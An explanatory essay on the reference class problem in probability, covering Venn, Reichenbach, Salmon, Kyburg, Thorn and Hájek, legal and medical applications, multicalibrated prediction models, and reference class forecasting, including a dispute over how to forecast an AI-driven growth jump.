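# The Reference Class Problem in Probability, Forecasting and Anthropic Reasoning

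## What the reference class problem is, and the rules proposed for choosing a class

The reference class problem arises when people use statistics to judge a particular person or event, called the single case. Every single case belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in some of them and rare in others. The probability of the outcome for the single case therefore depends on which class supplies the statistics. That class is called the reference class. The problem is to say which reference class, if any, gives the right probability for a single case. Insurers and doctors face this problem daily, mostly without noticing, and philosophers have proposed rules for choosing a class since the nineteenth century.

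John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance*, a book that first appeared in 1866 and that he rewrote for its third edition in 1888, introduced the difficulty through a man called John Smith. Smith is fifty, and the question is whether he will live to sixty-one. Suppose that eight out of ten men aged fifty live another eleven years. That figure is a relative frequency: the number of members of a class who have some outcome, divided by the number of members. It is also a conditional probability. With A for being a man of fifty and B for living to sixty-one, the probability of B given A is

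P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

which here equals 0.8. Forecasters call the same figure the base rate of survival in the class.

Direct inference is the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members, such as from "eight in ten men of fifty reach sixty-one, and Smith is a man of fifty" to "the probability that Smith reaches sixty-one is 0.8". In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Paul Thorn gives the example of inferring, from the premise that 5% of dogs have fleas, that the probability that the neighbour's dog Flint has fleas is 0.05. The conclusion is a guide to credence, meaning a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability.

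Smith might also be consumptive (have tuberculosis) and a native of a northern climate. Each attribute puts him in another class with its own survival rate, and Venn saw "no logical grounds of decision" among them. This problem does not arise in ordinary logic. If no man with a certain cancer lives five years, then no other true generalization can imply that a particular man with that cancer will live twenty. But in another of Venn's examples, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three frequencies can be true together, even though a thirty-year-old man with cancer in India belongs to all three classes.

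### Englishmen and consumptives in Madeira

Sometimes the competing classes are nested, as when men of fifty with consumption form a subset of all men of fifty. Venn thought this was the mild form of the problem. The narrower class is a better guide because its members resemble the individual more closely, but narrow classes have few members, so their averages are unstable. He advised starting with the narrowest class and dropping attributes one at a time "until we no longer gain more in quantity than we lose in quality".

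The problem is worse when a person belongs to two classes that only partly overlap and that give different probabilities. In an example from Venn, who admitted that the figures were fanciful, nine out of ten Englishmen are worse off for living in Madeira, while nine out of ten consumptives benefit from it. John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, must decide whether to go. His chance of benefiting is one in ten if he is classed as an Englishman and nine in ten if he is classed as a consumptive, and nobody has collected figures for consumptive Englishmen.

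We can infer little from the two frequencies about people who belong to both classes. Suppose 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives go to Madeira, 100 people belong to both groups, and everyone either benefits or suffers. Both rows of the following table fit Venn's figures exactly.

| | Consumptive Englishmen who benefit (of 100) | Other Englishmen who benefit (of 900) | Other consumptives who benefit (of 900) |
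|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Second possibility | 100 | 0 | 800 |

So Madeira might harm every consumptive Englishman or cure every one of them. Venn allowed that someone forced to choose would use the table for consumptives, since the state of the lungs probably matters more to health than place of birth, but that judgment relies on medical knowledge from outside the two tables. He pointed out that an insurance office could price Smith's policy from either table and be right in the long run, at least until consumptive Englishmen discovered which description earned the lower premium. But he held that the two figures imply "nothing whatever" about Smith himself. In his view, a probability is an average over a series of similar cases, so it cannot be justified for one man.

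That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help Smith decide whether to board the ship, and most later writers have wanted a rule that would.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The best-known rule comes from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who defined probability as the limit of a relative frequency in an endless sequence of trials. For a single case, he advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", as quoted in James Fetzer's *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* (1977). Reichenbach's example was a man of 21 with tuberculosis. Figures exist for men of 21 and for people with tuberculosis, but if they also exist for men of 21 with tuberculosis, those are the ones to use. Properties that make no difference to the frequency can be left out, such as the man's initials, which would narrow the class further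 but have no bearing on how long he lives.

The rule works well when the classes are nested and there is plenty of data, and it matches what insurers do when they charge an applicant with tuberculosis more. Reichenbach called talk of single-case probability "an elliptical mode of speech" that transfers to one case a figure true only of a class, so he did not think the rule revealed a probability belonging to the man himself. The class used for the man depends on what the person judging him knows.

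The rule sets no threshold for "reliable" statistics. If the survival rate is 80%, an estimate from 10,000 men has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, while an estimate from 25 men has a standard error of about 8 points. For Reichenbach, whether 25 men are enough depends on weighing the importance of the prediction against the reliability available. Two careful people with the same records can therefore choose different classes and give Smith different chances of survival.

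The rule gives no number in the Madeira example, because neither Englishmen nor consumptives are the narrower class and there are no statistics on consumptive Englishmen. Reichenbach recommended collecting those statistics, though that could take years.

A reference class can be narrowed until it contains only one event. Fetzer describes the last time he tried to start his car, a red 1970 Audi with 88,358.4 miles on it, in the right-most part of a three-car garage in Lexington, on a misty morning half an hour after he had drunk a cup of coffee. The car did not start. With enough such details, the description fits only that attempt. The frequency of starting in that class is 0, and would have been 1 if the car had started, so the figure merely restates the outcome. A class of one also can't show whether the damp or the coffee made a difference. Fetzer thought this was an insuperable objection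 to defining probability by frequencies. A defender of Reichenbach might reply that a class of one has no reliable statistics and so never qualifies, but that reply depends entirely on what counts as "reliable".

A narrow class can also be defined to give a chosen answer. Thorn imagines a class made up of a dachshund named Flint and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve. This class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but it would be a mistake to forecast Flint's lifespan from it. Reichenbach's rule can't exclude such classes because it has no test of which classes are genuine.

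### The broadest homogeneous class

Wesley Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, approached the question from the other end, by asking when a class needs no further division. A class A is homogeneous with respect to an outcome B if there is no property C for which

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

If fifty-year-old men with tuberculosis form a homogeneous class with respect to reaching sixty-one, then every subgroup has the same survival rate, whether the men are divided by birthplace, trade or anything else. Learning more about Smith would therefore not change his chance of reaching sixty-one.

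Salmon, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Venn under Reichenbach's supervision, wanted the broadest such class, whereas Reichenbach wanted the narrowest. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, Salmon argued that classes that are too narrow leave too little evidence for an inference. Splitting fifty-year-old consumptive men by their initials, for example, would not change the true frequency but would shrink the sample used to estimate it. On his rule, the class should exclude cases that differ from Smith in relevant ways and include all the rest. The two rules often agree in practice, because Reichenbach also ignored irrelevant properties, and someone following Salmon must choose a narrower class when evidence shows that a class is not homogeneous.

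The definition must restrict C, because otherwise C could be B itself. In a class of coin tosses where half land heads, the property "lands heads" divides the class into a part with frequency 1 and a part with frequency 0. Without a restriction, a class would be homogeneous only if everything or nothing in it had the outcome. Salmon required that C be logically independent of B and attach to an earlier event, but this is still too weak. For example, B could be a fatal accident in a town on a given day, and C the property of being a newspaper issue dated two days before an issue that reports such an accident. An issue with property C comes out before the accident, but it has that property only because of a report printed afterwards. C sorts the days almost perfectly but gives no grounds for saying that the accidents were predictable.

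Whether a class is objectively homogeneous depends on the world, not on what anyone knows about it. Salmon called a class "epistemically homogeneous" when nobody has found a relevant way to divide it, and practically homogeneous when people know that a relevant division exists but it would be impractical to carry out. Smith's doctor may know of no further relevant facts about consumptive men of fifty, while a difference in their lungs that no instrument of 1888 could detect still separates those who will live from those who will not. The doctor's figure is then the best available, even though the class is not objectively homogeneous.

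Objectively homogeneous classes may be rare. Salmon tied them to indeterminism, the view that earlier conditions do not settle every outcome, and his leading example was radioactive decay. If earlier conditions do settle who survives consumption, it seems that some property always separates those who survive from those who die, and the only homogeneous classes are those in which everyone survives or everyone dies. Smith's chance of survival would then be 0 or 1, and he would have no way to find out which.

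By this definition, the two classes in the Madeira example cannot both be homogeneous, as Venn had already noticed, because consumptive Englishmen would then have to benefit at rates of both one in ten and nine in ten. At least one of the classes needs dividing, but the obvious division produces the class of consumptive Englishmen, for which there are no figures.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed a rule for statistical explanations that openly depends on what people know. He called it the requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose someone explains Smith's survival by the high survival rate in a class A. If the accepted knowledge of the time implies that Smith also belongs to a narrower class within A, then that knowledge must also include the survival rate in the narrower class, and the rate must be the same as in A. (Hempel made an exception for rates that follow from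 the mathematics of probability alone.) An explanation can therefore be acceptable one year and fail the next, when somebody publishes a new table. Salmon disliked making the matter depend on anything as short-lived as a state of knowledge. But a person who has to decide now has only current knowledge to go on, and Hempel's condition has the merit of making this explicit. It helps Smith no more than Reichenbach's rule does. He is known to be a consumptive Englishman, but the survival rate for that class is unknown, so neither published figure meets the requirement.

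### Intervals in place of single numbers

The rules so far have produced either a single number or no probability at all. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability also allows an interval, because people seldom know a frequency exactly. The theory starts from two ideas stated in Kyburg and Choh Man Teng's *Evidential Probability*: probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, and the probability of a specific event should depend on everything known about it. If between 90% and 95% of swans are white, and all we know about a bird is that it is a swan, the probability that it is white is [0.9, 0.95].

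When several classes apply, Kyburg's rules remove some of the intervals and combine those that remain. Two intervals count as conflicting when neither lies inside the other. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out the final, 2006 version of the rules in three steps.

The first rule, richness, favours a figure based on a class and further statistical information over a conflicting figure based on that class alone. Suppose one pile of 52 cards has 13 red cards and a second pile of 52 has 39. A card is drawn from the second pile if two tosses of a fair coin both land heads, and from the first pile otherwise. Half of all the cards are red, but the chance of drawing a red one is (3/4 × 13/52) + (1/4 × 39/52) = 0.375. The rule favours 0.375 over 0.5 because it takes into account how the pile is chosen.

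Specificity is a more careful version of Reichenbach's preference for narrower classes. When one class lies within another and their intervals conflict, the narrower class overrides the broader one. If only 1% to 5% of Australian swans are white and the bird is Australian, the rule sets aside the figure for swans in general.

The precision rule applies to the intervals that remain. An interval that lies inside a wider one takes priority over it. If the intervals left after that still conflict, the probability is the shortest interval that covers them all. For example, we might know only that between 5% and 99% of today's tosses of a pound coin landed heads, while tosses of such coins in general land heads 49% to 51% of the time. The probability of heads is then [0.49, 0.51], even though today's tosses are the narrower class.

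Under these rules, a class with only one member does not override broader classes. The survival frequency in the class containing only John Smith is either 0 or 1, but beforehand we know only that it lies in the interval [0, 1]. Every other interval fits inside that one, so they do not conflict, and we use the more precisely known frequency for a broader class.

In the Madeira example, the chance of benefiting is [0.1, 0.1] for Englishmen, [0.9, 0.9] for consumptives and, because there are no data, [0, 1] for consumptive Englishmen. The specificity rule removes none of these intervals, since [0, 1] conflicts with neither of the others. The intervals for Englishmen and consumptives conflict with each other, so the probability that Smith will benefit is the shortest interval that covers both, [0.1, 0.9].

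This answer is honest but nearly useless to a man holding a ticket. It also doesn't bound the missing frequency, which could be 0 or 1, as the table of possible counts shows. The theory does make clear how better evidence would change the answer. If a modest survey put the rate among consumptive Englishmen between 0.3 and 0.6, that interval would conflict with both older figures and override them, and Smith's probability would become [0.3, 0.6].

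Kyburg himself conceded in the abstract of his article *The Reference Class* that under his 1974 system it was hard to be sure of having found the right class. In *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1991) acknowledged that conflicts between classes had been a problem for the theory when neither class contained the other, and they proposed another repair. Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, is among those who doubt that any such rule removes the problem.

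### An answer without statistics for the overlap

Reichenbach's followers assumed that no conclusion was possible in a case like Madeira without figures for the overlap between the two classes. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019), argues that a precise conclusion is often possible without those figures. He builds a new reference class out of the original two.

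A new class can be formed from all pairs of people in Madeira in which the first is an Englishman, the second is a consumptive, and both benefit or both suffer. Suppose there are 1,000 Englishmen, of whom 100 benefit, and 1,000 consumptives, of whom 900 benefit. Then both people benefit in 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs and both suffer in 900 × 100 = 90,000, so half the pairs in the new class benefit. John Smith paired with himself belongs to this class, because he is both an Englishman and a consumptive, and both members of the pair must have the same outcome. Direct inference from this class therefore gives him a 0.5 probability of benefiting.

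In general, if the outcome has frequency r₁ in one class and r₂ in the other, the frequency among the matched pairs is

r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)].

This is a theorem, and it needs no data on the overlap. When the evidence from the two classes is equal and opposite, the result is 0.5, which Thorn regards as more or less beyond doubt. A class with a frequency of 0.5 leaves the other class's figure unchanged. When both frequencies are above 0.5, the result is higher than either. Frequencies of 0.6 and 0.7, for example, give about 0.78, which is outside the interval [0.6, 0.7] that Kyburg and Teng would recommend. Thorn argues that they should accept his figure because their own richness rule favours the class of pairs.

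The theorem holds, but applying it to Smith requires several assumptions. One is that the preference for more specific classes carries over from classes of people to classes of pairs. Another is that the class of matched pairs is legitimate. Thorn excludes gerrymandered classes but gives no test for them, and some readers will suspect that a class defined partly by the outcome in question is gerrymandered. The method also applies only when nothing more informative is known about the overlap or any other narrower class to which Smith belongs. The resulting 0.5 is a credence about Smith, not an estimate of how consumptive Englishmen actually fare.

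A referee for the article raised the further difficulty that nothing limits the construction to pairs. If the frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, matched pairs give 0.5, but matched triples with one member from the first class and two from the second give 0.25, and the class of triples counts as more specific. Thorn can define a still more specific class that restores 0.5, but an opponent can then outdo it with quadruples, and so on without end. Thorn stops the regress by limiting how many members a group may have. He knows of no direct and compelling argument for the limit, but defends it by arguing that without one the same construction would defeat every direct inference, including those that everybody accepts.

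The most questionable assumption is that the outcome's frequency in the wider population makes no difference. John Pollock, whose rival method Thorn discusses, had a formula that includes this frequency and agrees with Thorn's only when the frequency is one half. Suppose that one in five of all visitors to Madeira benefits. Being English then lowers the chance from 20% to 10%, while being consumptive raises it from 20% to 90%, so the two effects no longer look equal and opposite. Pollock's formula, applied to the visitors, gives Smith a 0.8 chance of benefiting. Thorn objects that Pollock used the frequency among all objects, which leads to absurd results. If 1% of all objects have a property, and half the members of each of two classes have it, the formula puts the frequency in their overlap at about 99%. Counting only visitors to Madeira avoids the absurdity, but choosing that population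 is itself a choice of reference class.

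## Hájek's argument about every theory of probability, and predictions about individual people

Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, and as a reason to adopt some other theory. Alan Hájek disputed this in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). He argued that each of the main theories of probability either has its own version of the problem or avoids it only by giving no guidance about what to believe.

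### Five theories of probability

John Smith's survival rate varies with the class, which already illustrates the difficulty for frequentists. Those who follow Reichenbach in defining probability as a limiting frequency also have to choose an order for the cases. Suppose a coin tossed forever alternates between heads and tails, so the frequency of heads approaches 1/2. If we list the same tosses as two heads, one tail, two heads, one tail and so on, we never run out of heads or tails, and the frequency of heads approaches 2/3. Order in time seems natural for a coin, but we could list deaths from consumption by date or by place.

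In the classical theory, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. Suppose all we know about a square is that its side is at most one foot long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the side is under half a foot is 1/2. But a side under half a foot means an area under a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The probability depends on whether we treat lengths or areas as equally likely, just as a frequentist's probability depends on the choice of reference class.

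In Rudolf Carnap's logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. Smith's survival therefore has one probability relative to his age and another relative to his age and his consumption. Carnap advised using all the evidence one has, but the probability also depends on the language used to express that evidence. In one of his systems, after we have seen one white swan, the probability that the next swan is white is 2/3 if "white" is the only predicate in the language. It drops to 3/5 if the language also has a predicate for an unrelated property, such as being large.

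A propensity is a physical tendency of a situation to produce an outcome, and many philosophers hoped that propensities would give single cases probabilities of their own. Ronald Giere attached them to chance set-ups, such as a coin together with a device for tossing it. However, one toss belongs to many kinds of set-up. The tendency to land heads might be 1/2 for tosses by a human thumb and close to 1 for tosses with the exact force and height of this one. David Miller instead attached propensities to the state of the universe at the time, and James Fetzer to every condition relevant to the outcome. Either approach gives the toss a single probability, but nobody can describe such a situation fully or repeat it to find out what that probability is.

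Subjectivists hold that probabilities are credences. Bruno de Finetti required only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) points out that this allows someone to give a probability of 0.99 to the sun exploding tomorrow, provided they give 0.01 to its not exploding. Other subjectivists add that credences should follow those of an "expert", which can be a person, a known frequency or an objective chance. But experts can conflict. I might trust two forecasters enough to adopt either one's figure for rain if I heard it alone. If one says 0.9 and the other says 0.2 on the same morning, neither forecast settles what I should believe, just as the figures for Englishmen and for consumptives did not settle Smith's prospects in Madeira.

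Hájek granted that some versions of these theories escape the problem, but he called them "no-theory theories" because they leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's beliefs or actions. De Finetti's is the clearest example. If every coherent credence is acceptable, a table of survival rates gives Smith no reason to prefer one credence to another. A subjectivist can reply that people who start with different but open-minded credences tend to converge as they observe the same data. That reply is reasonable for coins, but Smith has to decide about Madeira before any data on consumptive Englishmen exist. Defenders of Miller can reply that a theory of what chance is need not also explain how to measure it. This seems right, but the insurer and the doctor still don't know which reference class to use.

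### The metaphysical problem and the epistemological one

Hájek separated two questions. The first, the metaphysical problem, is what could make one number the probability that Smith survives, when the number changes with how he is described. Hájek answered that no such number exists, because a probability always relates an outcome to a condition. He took conditional probability as basic, rather than deriving it from unconditional probabilities as the usual formula does. Speed is relative in the same way. A train passenger moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to her seat, and it makes no sense to ask which is her real speed.

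The epistemological problem is which of the many conditional probabilities Smith should use when he decides whether to sail. Hájek conceded that this problem remains.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that the metaphysical problem troubles only theories on which each event has a unique true probability. Some who believe in such probabilities think physics can supply them. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) proposes that a complete physical theory would settle how a finite sequence of events continues, and so which frequency counts, but allows that this information may be unavailable in practice. Its proposal therefore also leaves Smith with the epistemological problem.

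A more technical objection is that chances are not conditional probabilities. From the probability of rain on Tuesday given Monday's weather, together with a few other figures, we can calculate the probability of Monday's weather given rain on Tuesday. But rain on Tuesday has no tendency to produce Monday's weather. This is called Humphreys's paradox. Because of such objections, Suárez, in *The Chances of Propensities*, represents chances as separate probability functions, each labelled with the conditions that generate it. If Suárez is right, Hájek was wrong to represent chances as conditional probabilities, but his main point still holds because a chance is still relative to a set of conditions.

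The issue of *Synthese* that carried Hájek's article also contained a reply of sorts defending propensities, Max Albert's *The propensity theory* (2007). Albert restated the theory using Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which a model specifies which variables influence which others. He argued that this solves both Humphreys's paradox and the reference class problem, and that people can make decisions from given propensities without adding subjective probabilities. A causal model explains why Smith's lungs matter and his initials do not. But Albert's claim about decisions assumes that the propensities are known. Nobody knows the propensity of a consumptive Englishman like Smith to recover in Madeira, and anyone who did would not need the tables.

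The epistemological problem might also disappear if we stopped looking for a reference class. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* argues that credences can be calculated without reference classes, which are only part of one proposed method. Its own method treats every possible world that fits the known statistics as equally likely, and sets the credence in an outcome to the share of those worlds in which it occurs. This uses all the information at once, but it brings back the difficulty about the square, because which worlds count as equally likely depends on the vocabulary used to describe them.

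### Gatecrashers, smugglers and blue handbags

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the statistics conflict. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* discusses a case devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. An event sells 25 tickets, but 500 people are in the stands, so the probability that Alfred, one of the spectators, didn't pay is 0.95. A civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not to be true, yet few people think it should fine Alfred on this evidence.

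In a later version, Bolinger put Alfred in several classes at once. The following figures are adapted from hers, with 20 payers instead of 10, because with 10 the other counts would imply that Alfred had paid.

| Class to which Alfred belongs | Members | Paid | Probability that a member did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone present | 1,000 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |

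Alfred is the only Canadian Scout in the crowd. If groups of ten or three people are large enough for reliable statistics, Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes rules out using the whole crowd, but it doesn't settle whether to use the Scouts or the Canadians. Bolinger holds that a statistic should fix our credence only if we have reason to think its class is the relevant one. Even then, she argues, a high credence may not justify treating the matter as settled, because a mistake would wrong Alfred.

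Her main example is a real incident. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most black men in the club were attendants, but all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. The woman ignored the fact that his clothes put him in a class that contained no attendants.

Lawyers have an incentive to choose reference classes that help their clients. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a hypothetical woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and must show that the spill at least doubled her risk. She will compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the company will point out that she smokes. With a risk of 6 in 1,000 after the spill, she would win if the background risk was 2 in 1,000 and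 lose if it was 4 in 1,000.

Cheng's solution treats a choice of class as a choice of statistical model. Venn had left it to judgment how far to narrow a class before its averages became unreliable, but statisticians have formulas for striking that balance. One is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of rates estimated from the data and L is the probability of the data according to the model. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 20 of 200 women have an illness. Among the 100 smokers, 15 are ill, compared with 5 of the 100 non-smokers. Among the 100 women with blue handbags, 11 are ill, compared with 9 of the others.

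| Classes used | Rates estimated | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All women together | 1 | 132.0 |
| Smokers and non-smokers | 2 | 128.2 |
| Blue handbag and no blue handbag | 2 | 133.8 |

The criterion favours dividing the women by smoking and rejects the division by handbag, without relying on a juror's intuition. Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the best model, but he argues that a court doesn't need the best one because it only has to decide which side's class is better.

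This works best when there are data on every class in dispute. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), a comment on Cheng, the mathematician James Franklin accepts the approach as workable but notes that statisticians have other respectable methods. He prefers to identify the features that correlate with the outcome and use the class of people who share all of them. In *United States v. Shonubi*, for example, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried through New York's Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but it was reasonable to assume that this job was irrelevant to how much he carried.

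Franklin calls the problem unsolved when the class with all the relevant features is empty or tiny. Alfred's case is like this. We can use a formula to compare how well nationality and scouting predict payment across the crowd, but the only evidence of whether Canadian Scouts pay is whether Alfred paid, which is what the court is trying to establish.

### Sex as a reference class for pensions

The law sometimes forbids using a reference class even though its statistics are accurate. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay about 15% more into their pension fund than men on the same salary. Women live longer on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for women. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the higher contributions were unlawful sex discrimination.

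The Court accepted the mortality tables but reasoned that the Civil Rights Act protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women had still paid more because of the class the department put them in. Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in dissent that nobody can predict how long an individual will live, so a pension fund must rely on groups, and that sex was a reliable basis for grouping.

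Burger was right that every pension fund needs a reference class. A combined table for men and women also describes a class, and it predicts lifespan less well than separate tables. Salmon's rule would divide this class, because sex makes a difference to the outcome. The majority's position is easier to defend as a judgment about fairness, that employers may not use this division to set contributions, however well it predicts lifespan. That judgment does not imply that the combined table gives any woman's true chance of reaching eighty-five.

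### What a 3% risk means to a patient

Doctors tell patients about "their" risk using frequencies from studies of other people. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, uses the example of a Mayo Clinic chart on statins, which lower cholesterol. In one low-risk population, 3 in 100 people have a heart attack within ten years if untreated, and 2 in 100 if they take a statin. Doctors commonly take this to mean that a statin lowers each patient's own propensity to have a heart attack from 3% to 2%.

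Fuller argues that the data don't support this reading. Three heart attacks per hundred people could mean that everyone has a 3% propensity, or that three people are certain to have a heart attack and the other 97 are certain not to. Likewise, a statin that leads to one fewer heart attack per hundred people might prevent one and cause none, or prevent three and cause two. Fuller compares a study to an urn in which 3 of the 100 balls are grey. The 3% chance of having drawn a grey ball comes from the contents of the urn, not from any property of the ball in your hand.

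He therefore recommends interpreting the 3% as the credence a doctor should have if the study is the only evidence about the patient. Devanesan replies that this misses the real difficulty. A patient from the 3% population may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and her doctor still wouldn't know how to combine the different rates if the answer were called a credence. Devanesan adds that if a patient takes two drugs and nobody knows how they interact, no credence about the outcome is rational.

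Devanesan is right about the central point, and Fuller partly concedes it by admitting that his credence reflects a fact about the population and not facts particular to the person. But Fuller's proposal still corrects a mistake, because "your risk is 3%" sounds like a measurement of the patient's arteries, whereas a patient who hears "people in this study had a 3% rate" knows that more information could change the figure. Devanesan's claim about the two drugs goes too far, since the patient still has to decide whether to take them. Kyburg's intervals and Thorn's formula were attempts to say what she may believe in the meantime.

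### Two models that disagree about the same people

Hospitals, lenders and parole boards now use software to make predictions about thousands of individual people. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different probabilities, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that someone refused a loan on the basis of one model might have got it under another that is just as accurate, and so has grounds to question the decision.

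Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that it doesn't. Their argument builds on multicalibration, a condition that requires a model's predictions to be right on average in many reference classes at once. If f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, and y is 1 when the outcome happens and 0 when it doesn't, the model is multicalibrated over a collection of classes when

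|average of f(x) in S − average of y in S| ≤ ε

for every class S in the collection, where ε is a small permitted error. Predictions for smokers must match the rate among smokers, predictions for women must match the rate among women, and so on. The classes may overlap, and they may also depend on the predictions themselves.

Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether patients will be readmitted, and both pass this test for every age group and each sex. Their predictions differ for 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. Model A gives each of these patients a 0.3 probability of readmission, and model B gives each of them 0.7. These 2,000 patients form a new reference class, and the hospital can count how many of them were readmitted.

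| Readmitted, of 2,000 | Observed rate | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,400 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

The two models' predictions are 0.4 apart, so at least one model is wrong by 0.2 or more, whatever the rate turns out to be. If the rate is 0.5, the hospital can raise A's predictions for this group by 0.2 and lower B's by 0.2. Each model's average squared error in the group then falls from 0.29 to 0.25. If A's prediction is higher for some patients and B's is higher for others, the hospital treats the two sets of patients as separate classes.

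The hospital can repeat this wherever large disagreements remain. Each correction reduces the squared error of at least one model by at least a fixed amount, and squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end with two models that seldom differ by much. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that about 34,000 records are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. The guarantee depends on future patients resembling those in the records, so a hospital whose intake changes would have to check again.

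This is an advance on the older rules, which could not use a disagreement to find out who was mistaken. But it works because there are 2,000 patients to count. Roth and Tolbert say that it does not solve the problem for a single person, who may be one of the few the models still disagree about. Even where the models agree on 0.5, the group might consist of 2,000 people who each have an even chance, or of 1,000 who are bound to return and 1,000 who are not. Suppose a third model gives one of these patients 0.9 and agrees with the others about everyone else. Its average prediction for the group is higher by 0.0002, which is far too small a difference for 2,000 outcomes to reveal. The patient's own outcome would not settle the matter either, because both 0.5 and 0.9 are compatible with her being readmitted or not.

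## Forecasting from past cases, and the dispute over which cases resemble AI

Anyone who forecasts a project or a new technology has to decide which past cases to learn from. Psychologists distinguish two approaches. The inside view starts from the details of the case and the causes at work in it. The outside view sets those details aside and starts from the record of similar cases.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the distinction to a school textbook on judgement and decision making that he helped write about fifty years ago. In a 2023 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, he recalled asking each member of the team to write down, independently, when they would hand in the finished book. All the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had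 never finished and most of the others had taken seven to ten years, and he rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. Yet his own written answer had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway, and Kahneman later wrote that the book took eight more years.

This error is called the planning fallacy. People expect a task to take less time than similar tasks took, even when they know how long those tasks took. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes two experiments that show it. In one, people who had to plan exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only had to name a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so detailed planning had made the forecasts worse. In the other, Japanese students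 expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects at Oxford, turned the outside view into a three-step procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner chooses a class of past projects broad enough for reliable statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how outcomes such as cost overruns varied within that class, and uses that distribution to correct the estimate for the new project. Flyvbjerg helped to write British transport guidance in 2004 that applied this method to railways. Based on past projects, planners had to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance.

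The procedure leaves the choice of class to the planner. The choice was easy for a school textbook, but Kahneman admitted that a film could belong with the director's earlier films or with others of its genre. He thought Flyvbjerg would advise looking at several classes and, if their results differed, doing "some more thinking". That is sensible, but it gives the planner no rule for choosing between conflicting figures, which was also the problem for John Smith when the figures for Englishmen and consumptives pointed to different conclusions about Madeira.

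### Reference class tennis

AI forecasters disagree about the reference class far more than railway planners do. One well-known dispute was about the "Singularity", here meaning a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. On the forum LessWrong, a user called taw put belief in the Singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil. By taw's count, none of those beliefs had ever come true, so taw argued that people should dismiss this one too.

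The economist Robin Hanson preferred a class made up of the few occasions on which growth had sped up dramatically. Yudkowsky lists Hanson's figures:

| What was growing | Start | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Human hunters (population) | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

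Hanson extrapolated that after the next jump the economy would double every one to two weeks. The method is rough, because each kind of growth in the table is between about 60 and 270 times as fast as the one before. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives anything from three weeks to three months, so the answer also depends on how we measure today's growth.

Taw's and Hanson's records could both be accurate, because taw counted beliefs and Hanson counted changes in growth. Hanson's class contains only jumps, so it's better suited to estimating how fast growth would be after another jump than to estimating whether AI will cause one. Taw's class could never include a correct prediction of the end of the world, because nobody would be left to record it.

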